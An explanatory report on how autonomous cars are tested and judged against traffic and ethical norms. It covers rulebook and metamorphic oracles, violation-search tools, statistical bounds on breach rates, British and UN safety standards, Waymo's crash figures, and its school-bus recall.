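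Formal rules give consistent verdicts that anyone can inspect, but they also give verdicts in situations their writers never considered. Comparing the vehicle with expert drivers works better in such situations, and it fits Britain's standard of the careful and competent driver. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) divides that standard into broad types of scenario, such as junctions and encounters with emergency vehicles, and lists behaviours the car must show in each. The paper calls writing such a list "tedious at best, and infeasible at worst".

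Experts also disagree. Suppose 20 driving examiners watch the cyclist scene, and 12 would wait while eight would cross the line. A majority verdict would fail a car for doing what eight careful drivers would do. A better oracle fails only what nearly all the examiners reject, such as the close pass, and refers the disputed choice to whoever has authority over the norm. The panel should also include cyclists. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) models the priorities of policymakers, vulnerable road users and passengers as separate functions, so a tester can see when a manoeuvre benefits the passenger at the cyclist's expense.

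A metamorphic test compares two runs that differ in one respect, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either run. *DeepTest* (2017), an early example, checked that a car's steering angle stayed nearly the same when the researchers blurred the camera image or changed the lighting. Other metamorphic tests require the car's behavior to change. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), for example, the car should slow down if a pedestrian appears at the roadside.

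This kind of test works well for norms of equal treatment. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) requires the vehicle to drive identically in two scenes that differ only in a person's protected attributes, such as gender or skin tone. This requirement is impractical if the vehicle's driving varies between repeated runs of the same scene. According to *DeepTest*, a test that allows little difference in driving raises many false alarms, while one that allows a lot misses faults.

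Repeated runs help to distinguish unequal treatment from chance variation. Suppose the car passes a cyclist in work clothes 200 times and one in sports clothing 200 times, with average gaps of 1.80 and 1.92 metres. If the gaps in each group have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the standard error of the difference is 0.1 × √(2/200) = 0.01 metres. The observed difference is 12 times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly every pass satisfies a 1.5-metre rule, so a test that only checked compliance with that rule would have missed the unequal treatment.

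Somebody still has to decide which changes should make no difference to what the car does. Tang and colleagues include age among the protected attributes. That fits unavoidable collisions, but in everyday driving the test would fail a car for giving an unpredictable child more room, which the EU expert group explicitly allows. Another of their relations requires the car to be more likely to hit pedestrians who are crossing illegally than those crossing legally. That is a contested moral position, even when it is written as a metamorphic relation.

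Tang and colleagues tried their method on the driving software built into a commercial simulator. In one scene, they set the car's speed at 100 km/h so that it could not stop, with a woman ahead and a girl in the left lane. The car tended to hit the girl. In another scene, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. Tang and colleagues do not report what happened when the woman and the girl changed places, so a tendency to swerve left would explain the first result just as well as a preference about age.

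Metamorphic tests also cannot detect a fault that affects everyone alike. A car that passes every cyclist at 0.8 metres treats them all equally.

### ScenicRules

A rulebook can serve as an oracle for scenes in which the car cannot satisfy every rule. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, built a public benchmark on this idea, with 19 rules in seven priority groups:

- safety-critical rules;
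- road compliance;
- safety-enhancing rules, which promote safer and smoother traffic;
- precautionary measures against foreseeable risks;
- social interpretability, meaning that others can predict what the car will do;
- progress towards the destination;
- passenger comfort.

Users can reorder whole groups. For an ambulance on duty, for example, they might rank progress above road compliance.

Each broken rule adds 2^m to the car's error value, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. If a rulebook ranks collisions first, then clearance, the solid line and delay, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Squeezing past a cyclist scores 4, crossing the solid line to pass scores 2, and waiting scores 1. Dividing by the maximum of 15 gives 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. No combination of lower-ranked breaches can outweigh a higher one, as in any strict ranking. But the error value does not depend on how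 badly the car breaks a rule.

The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents. Chang and colleagues chose the common ones from thousands of combinations of manoeuvres and positions, each time adding the combination least like those already chosen. A language model turned collision reports from California into the near-accident scenarios, and a person usually made minor corrections.

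Two simple research drivers were tested in simulation, with each scenario run 30 times using different values. One followed a given path using written rules, and the other had been trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average error value and the share of runs in which the driver broke at least one rule.

| Scenarios | Rule-based: error | Rule-based: runs with a breach | Learned: error | Learned: runs with a breach |
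|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, cars only | 0.127 | 76.6% | 0.134 | 96.9% |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | 0.124 | 86.4% | 0.161 | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, cars only | 0.470 | 99.3% | 0.252 | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 0.265 | 98.0% | 0.105 | 92.7% |

The learned driver did worse in common scenes and better in near-accidents, so a developer could make either driver look better by changing the mix of test scenes. The high breach rates are less alarming than they look because a run counts as a breach even if the driver broke only a comfort rule, and because the software used the results of earlier runs to look for values that would cause more breaches.

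Chang and colleagues also checked the rulebook itself against human preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. It matched the majority preference in 80.9% of cases, which left little room for improvement, since the typical individual agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time. In one disagreement, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rulebook ranked changing lane to restore the clearance higher, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

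Small changes in a rule's wording also affected the verdicts. Requiring only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road changed 69 preferences. A different way of classifying vehicles as in front or to the side changed only 23 preferences, but it changed which rule decided the comparison in 251 cases. An engineer who relied on the stated reason might repair the wrong behaviour.

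The running example involves a cyclist, but none of the benchmark's 200 common scenes contains one, because the generator for those scenes supports only cars and pedestrians.

### Searching for breaches

In most randomly varied scenes, nothing goes wrong. Search-based testing uses each result to choose a scene more likely to cause a breach. Sun and colleagues' tool works out the different ways to break a law, then scores how close each run came to breaking it. If the limit is 80 km/h, a run that peaks at 78 is closer to a breach than one that peaks at 60. The tool keeps the closest scenes, alters and recombines them, and runs the new scenes. Sun and colleagues got Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, to break 14 of the 24 laws they tested. There was also an accident in 173 of the test cases.

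Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, made the search faster with a tool called SLaFE. A language model reads the law and extracts the conditions for breaking it, including the region of road involved. The search then maximises

score = (reachable area where the car would break the law) / (all the area the car can reach)

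If the car can reach 100 square metres of road and 40 of them lie on an occupied crossing, the score is 0.4. SLaFE raises the score by placing other vehicles in the lawful space and clearing a path to the unlawful space. It also reuses promising scenes when testing similar laws.

SLaFE found violations of all ten tested laws within three hours of computing time, after an average of 5.5 simulations per law. Without sharing scenes, it found violations of nine laws and needed an average of 11.7 simulations per law. The best earlier tool also found violations of nine laws.

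These counts show that breaches are possible but not how often they would happen, and they apply to an older release, Apollo 7.0. Four of the ten laws concerned parking, and SLaFE sets the car's start and end points so that its route passes through places where violations are likely. If SLaFE chose an illegal parking place as the destination, the car broke the law by going where the test sent it. That would still be a fault in how the car accepts destinations.

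A person has to examine the violations the search finds, because some may have been unavoidable. Sun and colleagues' tool, for example, can put obstacles anywhere, even "a meteorite on the crosswalk". Testers can check whether a careful driver could have avoided the violation in the same scene. They should also count distinct causes instead of violations. The tool in *ROMAN* (2026) produced one scenario with 18 violations, several of which may have followed from a single mistake.

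The scenes are also useful for training. In *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021) retrained a learned driver on the violations their tool had found, and then found fewer in the new version. After retraining, a developer needs to search again for new scenes, because success on the old ones may only show that the network has learned those scenes.

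Companies have been slower to adopt these methods. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) considered Zhong and colleagues' approach promising, but many of their own scenarios were recordings they could not freely change.

### The ambulance example

*On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, by Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, sets out four challenges in testing ethical behaviour: generating revealing scenarios, choosing among ethical theories, building an oracle, and involving a diverse range of people. It illustrates them with an automated car that can let an ambulance approaching from behind through only by damaging another vehicle, mounting a kerb or endangering someone.

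Two kinds of scenario are useful for testing. In one, the road beside the car is empty, so failing to give way is clearly wrong. In the other, the options are nearly equal morally, which tests whether the ethical model itself makes sense.

For a duty-based theory, Akintunde and colleagues give blocking the ambulance a value of −1, damaging a car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. The oracle passes an action if

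value of the ideal action − value of the car's action ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance. If the car blocks the ambulance to avoid scraping another car, it falls 0.5 short of the ideal and fails, provided ε is below 0.5. If it blocks the ambulance because giving way would mean hitting a pedestrian, it has chosen the ideal action and passes.

Most of the ethical judgement lies in choosing the numbers. If damage to several cars adds up, scraping two is as bad as blocking the ambulance, and scraping three is worse, whatever the patient's condition. *Testing Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Mousavi, 2023), a set of slides on the same project, assigns −1 to killing a person and +1 to giving way. These sum to zero, so running someone over to let the ambulance pass scores no worse than blocking it safely. The values are only illustrations, but they show how easily a plausible scale can produce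 an absurd result.

A theory based on consequences would instead add up the effects on everyone, including the patient. A virtue-based oracle would compare the car with a "robotic saint", a model of an ideal driver. The three could give different verdicts on the same run, and Akintunde and colleagues do not try to choose between them. They propose to show stakeholders a selection of passes and failures, and to adjust the ethical model wherever people reject a verdict. The process ends when the stakeholders accept the verdicts, even if the car still fails some tests. Each group of stakeholders can also develop its own model, and the groups can use the differences between their models in negotiation.

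This was a proposal without an experiment. A developer that can adjust the oracle after seeing its car's results may reclassify failures as acceptable behavior. The developer should therefore finalize the oracle before testing a release and save any changes for the next round.

### Trolley dilemmas as validation tests

Dilemmas are convenient tests because each has only a few options, and surveys such as the Moral Machine supply a popular answer. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that using them as tests is a category mistake.

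A benchmark consists of a dataset and a measure of performance. An image recognition dataset contains a correct label for each picture, but a moral dilemma is designed to have no correct answer. Philosophers vary its details until people's intuitions change, then look for an explanation. For example, it seems permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push someone in front of it to save the same five. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a paper about abortion, where she used such contrasts to study duties to avoid harm and duties to help. The contrasts can suggest an explanation of the intuitions, but they don't settle what anyone should do about the trolley.

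Matching the Moral Machine answers therefore shows only that a car makes the same choices as the average player. LaCroix fears that researchers and companies will come to treat this match as ethical performance, and that a manufacturer could then call a car ethical because it scored well on trolley problems.

Someone who denies that there are moral facts could object that public opinion is the best available standard. LaCroix accepts that survey data would then be the right tool, but replies that researchers often present their results as more than facts about opinion.

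A better reply is to use dilemmas only to test whether a car complies with an adopted norm. German law prohibits weighting people by personal characteristics when a collision is unavoidable. A tester can put an old and a young person in a car's two possible paths, swap them, and check whether the car's choice follows age. The legislature has already set the expected result, so the test requires no claim about moral truth. LaCroix would accept dilemmas as validation tools if the correct moral theory were already settled. That argument leaves room for this use, because a binding law determines what the car must do even while the theory remains unsettled.

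This reply works only for norms that someone with authority has already chosen. Passing such a test also gives no evidence of how the car treats cyclists on an ordinary trip.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose the car breaches a norm with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a breach is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

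(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean encounters, the breach rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean encounters. A single breach raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the number of encounters needed to about 47,000.

Even at that rate, a large fleet could still breach the norm several times a week.

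The encounters must also resemble the ones the norm is meant to cover. Thirty thousand passes on the same wide road reveal little about behavior on narrow roads. If only 300 of the passes took place at night, the bound for night driving is 1%, however low the overall bound is. The formula does not apply to breaches found by a search, because the search selects scenes for their difficulty.

Testing more norms also raises the chance that the car will pass at least one test by luck. If its true breach rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 for each of 20 norms, it has a 5% chance on each norm of completing 30,000 encounters without a breach. On average, it will pass one of the 20 tests this way.

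The oracle's errors matter more as the limit gets stricter. For *PlanContext* (2026), a benchmark of driving decisions, three reviewers checked 11,500 automated evaluations and disagreed with about 0.7% of them. That error rate is low enough for comparing models, but it is 70 times the breach rate in question. If all the errors were false alarms, 30,000 lawful encounters would produce 210 alarms for people to review. Missed breaches are worse, because if the oracle misses half of them, 30,000 encounters without an alarm support a limit of only 2 in 10,000. Reviewing alarms will never reveal missed breaches, so people also have to check a sample of the encounters the oracle passed.

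### New releases and simulated encounters

The 30,000 encounters are evidence about the software release that was driving at the time. Li and colleagues showed experimentally that retraining can undo behaviour that nobody meant to change. The old encounters are still some evidence about a new release, but no formula determines how much. A developer who counts each old encounter as a tenth of a new one has the equivalent of 3,000 and needs 27,000 more. If the test cars together meet 500 suitable cyclists a day, that takes 54 days, which is too slow for a company that releases software every month. A safety case should therefore state which release produced each piece of evidence.

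Simulation can supply a million encounters in far less time, and if all are clean, the bound is 3 in a million. But that is a bound on breaches in the simulator. On the road, the rate can be higher by as much as the share of encounters in which the simulator gives the wrong verdict:

real breach rate ≤ simulated breach rate + rate of mismatch

To estimate the mismatch, a developer can recreate real encounters in the simulator and compare the verdicts. If they agree in all of 300 encounters, the 3/n rule applies again, and the mismatch could still be as high as 1%. The million simulated encounters then support a limit of about 1%, not 3 in a million.

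The same 300 encounters provide more evidence if measurements are compared instead of verdicts. If the simulated gap to the cyclist was always within 10 centimetres of the real one, a simulated gap of 1.9 metres is good evidence that the car would respect a 1.5-metre limit, while a gap of 1.55 metres is not. This still assumes that the 300 encounters include the conditions that cause large errors, such as low sun behind the cyclist.

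Some simulations leave out whole classes of error. Sun and colleagues gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects, as its developer recommended, because its perception software was unfinished. Their tests could find bad decisions, but not a breach caused by failing to detect a cyclist. The pass criterion can also be flawed. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) notes that many simulated tests judge safety mainly by whether the car leaves its lane, and shows a car that passes the test at 50 km/h despite a high risk of an accident. A car that drove too close to a cyclist could also pass if it stayed in its lane.

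## Deciding whether a vehicle is good enough to release

Tests show how often a release breaks a norm in the situations the developer tried. Before the release goes to the whole fleet, someone also has to decide how good those results must be and which human drivers to use as the comparison.

### Four standards

The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, proposed three possible safety standards for automated cars in Britain: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, or safer than the average driver. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's Department for Transport, everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. A fourth standard is the EU expert group's rule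 that no category of road user may face more risk than from conventional driving.

| Standard | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | The fleet's crash rate and that of all human drivers | Harm to a small group, and how low the bar is |
| Careful and competent driver | The car's driving and that of a good human driver | Mistakes that no human would make |
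| No at-fault crashes | The cause of each crash | Crashes that the car provoked or could have avoided |
| No group worse off | Each group's risk with and without automated cars | Whether the fleet improves safety at all |

The average driver is the easiest benchmark to compare with and to beat. Suppose impaired or distracted drivers account for a tenth of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. If the others have a crash rate of 1, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. A fleet with a rate of 1.5 would crash 21% less often than the average driver but 50% more often than drivers who are sober and paying attention.

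A ban on at-fault crashes avoids penalizing the car for other people's mistakes. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a similar requirement from the draft of the UN's new rules, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". But if a car brakes sharply for no reason and the vehicle behind hits it, the driver behind usually gets the blame, and a close pass that frightens a cyclist without touching them isn't a crash.

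A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would satisfy the rule about groups, so that rule works best alongside one of the other standards.

### What a careful and competent driver is

*Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) notes that British law already judges human drivers against the benchmark of a careful and competent driver. Driving below this standard is careless, and driving far below it is dangerous. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without those cars.

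The phrase "careful and competent driver" is vague. Participants in six government workshops gave it moderate support but often found it ambiguous. They liked one person's suggestion of using the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, which defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Two British agencies have adapted the examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles.

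Although this makes the standard much easier to apply, an examiner who watches a car for an hour can spot poor habits but not a failure that happens once in 10,000 encounters.

Some respondents wanted a higher standard, since machines don't get tired or drunk. The Department for Transport decided against one because nobody had defined it, it would go beyond the UN rules, and it could delay the safety benefits. The first reason is the best, because many of the behaviours people listed for a "higher" standard, such as spotting hazards early, were ones others expected of any careful driver.

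### The British draft principles

The Department for Transport published its draft statement of safety principles on 17 June 2026. The transport secretary would have to give particular regard to ten principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely:

1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code.
2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards.
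4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably and signal intentions clearly.
6. Improve road safety for everyone.
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
9. Drive autonomously only within the system's design limits.
10. Take account of the territory where the vehicle operates.

The draft does not rank the principles, so it leaves open what a car should do when obeying a road marking would make a hazard worse. Principle 1 may also give some force to Highway Code advice that is not law, such as leaving cyclists 1.5 metres of space, but the examples listed under the principle are all binding rules, such as speed limits and road markings.

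The principles describe behaviour because most respondents and workshop participants understood careful driving that way, and because examiners can test behaviour before a car enters service. The same principles could later help the government judge a single incident. The department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That doesn't follow if the software also makes errors that no careful driver would, such as failing to see a pedestrian in plain view. The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring the government to assess the fleet's actual performance every year.

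Some people had proposed a numerical target, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or matching the safest few per cent of them. *Automated vehicles* gives three reasons for rejecting this. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results. Crash rates vary between types of road, and local police data are not always reliable enough to set a benchmark. Collision figures also arrive too late for a decision made before the vehicle is in service. The third problem will remain for every new release, but the first two should shrink as fleets grow and records improve, so the government may want to reconsider a target for vehicles already in use.

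Principle 6 includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is weaker than the EU group's rule. If automated cars halved injuries to car occupants but raised injuries to cyclists by 5%, the EU rule would forbid it. Under the British draft, someone would have to decide whether 5% was disproportionate, and whether to compare it with the occupants' gain or with the cyclists' existing risk. The consultation paper argues that better overall safety should not come at any group's expense. Deleting the word "disproportionate" would make the principle consistent with that argument.

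Principle 10 covers comparisons with human drivers and data derived from them, which should come from comparable places and circumstances and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This stops a maker from passing a vehicle by comparing it with drunk drivers or with traffic in another country. The wording covers data used to judge whether a vehicle is safe, but it is less clear whether it covers the recordings a driving policy learns from. "Law-abiding" is also hard to apply. Most drivers sometimes speed, so a maker might select stretches of lawful driving instead of lawful drivers. A crash rate calculated from those stretches would be too low, because many crashes begin when a driver breaks the law.

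The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its own response by early December. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027.

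### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations approved its rules for automated driving in two versions. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model that countries, including the United States, may incorporate into their own law. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not incorporate it.

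Despite the vote, Regulation No. 185 can take effect only after countries have had six months to object, according to the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. It will then do so unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation was expected to take effect in about a month.

The rules have four main parts:

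- **Safety management system:** The maker needs processes for managing safety from development until after deployment, with regular internal and external audits.
- **Safety case:** This must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Test credibility:** The maker must show that its simulations and other tests are good enough to support its conclusions. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.
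- **Monitoring in service:** The maker must investigate and report safety-relevant events on the road and use them to update its list of hazards.

None of this sets a pass mark. The regulation requires a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, but only as a "general concept". Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each maker would explain how it applies the concept in each country. A maker could compare its car with a model of a reference driver, assess behaviour as the British draft does, or combine the two, and no method would count as better than another. This is reasonable while the methods are new, but two makers could meet the same standard with very different levels of caution around pedestrians.

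Makers must also demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and road trials. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance for ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2025) describes a much more detailed Chinese method, which divides driving into 12 core tasks and checks 398 criteria. An auditor can check a vehicle against such a list far more easily than against a general duty to comply. However, with so many criteria, some are bound to conflict in some scenes, and the developer must then decide which takes priority.

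Two other proposals for the UN guidance, both in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), deal with particular conflicts. Under one, the system needs ways to detect and respond to instructions from police and other officials, such as an order to move out of the way or not to overtake. The other, a British proposal, clarifies that the duty not to disrupt traffic unreasonably allows a car to slow for a traffic light or wait at a turn, even if others then have to adjust their speed. This settles the conflict with an exception, without ranking one duty above the other. By the same reasoning, a car that waits for a pedestrian to finish crossing does not disrupt traffic unreasonably.

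When norms conflict and there is no such guidance, the maker should include its own ranking of the norms in the safety case and explain its reasons, so that the approval authority can challenge it.

### What Waymo's crash figures show

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, which is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95% lower.

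Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. The human rate comes from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, since a collision between two human drivers would otherwise count only once against the mileage of both.

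Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo could not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, largely because the human crash rate is much higher in San Francisco.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles and concludes that the cars crash less often than human drivers. The count covers crashes that IIHS researchers judged police would normally have recorded.

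These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver. The company cannot calculate a crash rate for careful and competent drivers because nobody records how far people drive while sober and attentive. In its tests before release, it instead compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and looking at the hazard. Even so, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate below 18% of the average to do better than Waymo's cars.

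The evidence on fault is less direct. Front-to-rear collisions accounted for 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes, but the figures do not show which vehicle was to blame. Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, because people usually claim against the driver they blame. One analysis that used data from Waymo found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

The figures also suggest that the main groups outside the car are better off. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But the published figures do not give separate results for children or disabled people, both of whom the British draft names. They would also do little to satisfy Principle 10, because they compare the cars with all drivers in American cities, including drunk drivers.

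Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, through its safety case, and uses the crash data afterwards as a check rather than as proof. This is the right order, because the 271 million miles cover many releases. By the 3/n rule, a new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it beat the average driver's rate of 0.21 per million miles, and Waymo might have replaced it by then.

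### Whether a low crash rate can excuse a breach

A new release might keep Waymo's low crash rate but fail to yield to pedestrians more often than the last one did. The company could argue for releasing it anyway. Holding the cars back while average drivers cover 10 million miles in their place would lead to about 31 more injury crashes, and those injuries matter more than making some pedestrians wait. Pedestrians benefit too, since they are far less likely to be injured than they would be among human drivers.

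This is a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but a much weaker one for the new release, because the alternative to that release is seldom human driving. The company can usually keep the previous release in service, or route cars away from the affected crossings, and so preserve most of the safety benefit while engineers fix the fault.

Injury figures are also a very poor measure of how often cars yield to pedestrians. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271 million miles. If we assume, for illustration, that a car met a pedestrian with right of way once every two miles, the fleet had about 136 million such encounters. It could have failed to yield in 1% of them, or 1.36 million times, and still had only seven injury crashes if the other pedestrians stepped back. Waymo's cars also illegally passed stopped school buses despite their low crash rate.

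A court may give a human driver a lighter penalty for driving at a pedestrian on a crossing if the driver has gone forty years without a crash, but the act is still unlawful. There is a stronger case for being strict with software, because every car in the fleet has the same fault and will repeat it at the same crossings.

The company has a better case if the low crash rate depends on the breach. Suppose that stopping for everyone who stands near a kerb caused many rear-end collisions. Safety and yielding would then conflict, and the developer should propose an exception to the norm and ask the regulator to approve it. To justify the exception, the developer needs evidence that yielding itself causes the collisions, rather than the fleet's overall crash rate. It could, for example, compare otherwise similar encounters in which the car did and did not stop.

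A new release can also miss the limit and still be an improvement. If the current software fails to yield to pedestrians in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and the new version in 1 of every 5,000, rejecting the new version for missing a limit of 1 in 10,000 would leave pedestrians worse off. The regulator should allow the new version and set a deadline for meeting the limit.

### A safety case for yielding to pedestrians

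A safety case for a whole vehicle is very long, so the sketch below covers a single norm. Its limits and results are invented.

The claim is that this release fails to give way in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters at zebra crossings, by day and night, on British roads with speed limits up to 30 mph. The 1 in 10,000 limit applies separately to children, older people and disabled people. Giving way means that nobody on the crossing or waiting to use it has to stop, step back or hurry because of the car.

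The argument is that the car gives way if it detects the pedestrian in time, approaches slowly enough to stop, and then chooses to stop. At 30 mph, with half a second to respond and gentle braking of 4 m/s², it needs about 29 metres to stop. If a parked van hides the crossing until the car is 15 metres away, it has to approach no faster than about 20 mph. The claim that it gives way therefore depends partly on the car's speed before any pedestrian is visible.

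| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians at least 29 metres away | Detection distances from track tests and road logs, for each group and in poor light | The logs omit people whom the sensors never detected |
| It slows down when it cannot see that far | Track and simulator runs with vehicles parked beside the crossing | The simulated sensors see round obstacles better than the real ones |
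| It chooses to give way | More than 30,000 road encounters for each group, with no recorded failure | The test oracle overlooks failures |
| The evidence applies to this release | Records of the software version in every test | Engineers changed the software after testing |
| The test encounters resemble normal traffic | A comparison of test sites with a random sample of crossings | Pedestrians near the test sites have learned to hang back from the cars |

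The failure rate can also be misleadingly low if pedestrians don't trust the cars. They may wait so far from the kerb that the software doesn't count them as waiting to cross, and so doesn't record when a car fails to yield to them. To find this out, someone has to watch the crossings from outside the car or interview pedestrians.

Doubts about the oracle are easier to check. Suppose reviewers watch 1,000 randomly chosen encounters that the oracle passed and find two in which a pedestrian had to step back. That suggests a failure rate of about 1 in 500, which is 20 times the limit, so the claim fails even though the log shows no failures. The maker's engineers have little incentive to look for such cases, so the reviewers should work independently of the team that wants the release, and their pay should not depend on the result.

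The developer can then fix the software and the oracle and rerun the tests, or narrow the claim. If both failures happened at night, it might ask to release the software for daytime use only. It would need a fresh sample of daytime encounters to support this, because removing the night-time cases after seeing the failures would make the remaining results look better than they are.

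## Finding and correcting breaches on the road

A release that meets every limit in its safety case will still sometimes break norms. The developer then has to find the breach, work out its cause and decide what the cars may do in the meantime. The best-documented example is the behaviour of Waymo's cars around school buses. In the US, a driver who meets a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm generally has to stop and wait until the signals end, because children may be crossing.

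### How breaches come to light

Makers have to report crashes, but a breach that hurts nobody stays unknown unless someone looks for it or happens to see it. Engineers can check the car's log, which records what the sensors detected, how the software expected others to move and what the car did. A large fleet produces far more data than people can review, so engineers search the logs for signs of trouble such as hard braking, but that search would miss a car that smoothly passed a stopped school bus.

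A compliance monitor, like the one Jian and colleagues ran in the Chinese competition, searches for the breach itself by checking the driving against formalised traffic law. For school buses, the rule could be

always (stopped for a school bus with active signals → stay stopped until the signals end)

The monitor reports a breach if the car starts to move while the log still lists the signals as active. It can check every encounter, including those nobody else saw. But like a runtime guard, it can record a breach as lawful if the car never detected the flashing lights or a person told the car there were none. Running slower, more accurate detection software on the stored video would catch some of these cases.

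The other sources don't depend on the car's perception, but each has large gaps.

| Source | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Traffic citations | Breaches that no officer or camera recorded, or that nobody pursued |
| Cameras on buses and at junctions | Everything that happens where there is no camera |
| Complaints and news reports | Breaches without a witness who takes the trouble to report them |
| Crash reports | Every breach without a collision |

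Comparing two independent sources gives an estimate of how many breaches both missed. Suppose that, on routes where the buses carry cameras, the monitor finds 40 breaches and the cameras find 25, of which 20 are in both lists. The monitor found 20 of the cameras' 25, or 80%. If it found 80% of all breaches, there were 50 in total, and five are in neither list. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if the same conditions, such as low sun, cause both the car's sensors and the bus cameras to miss breaches.

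### Why the cars moved off

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, near children getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. It had only this one incident on file, but considered earlier ones likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

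Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way.

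Waymo had therefore not changed any norm. The software had apparently ranked the two norms wrongly before August too, but the two did not conflict under the old predictions. The table shows what the filing implies for each combination.

| | Not obstructing ranked first | Bus signals ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions before 20 August | Car stays | Car stays |
| Predictions from 20 August | Car moves off | Car stays |

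Waymo fixed the problem by changing the ranking, so that staying stopped for a school bus with active signals now takes priority over keeping out of other vehicles' way. This was better than only restoring the old predictions, which would have left the wrong ranking in place, and a later release could have exposed it.

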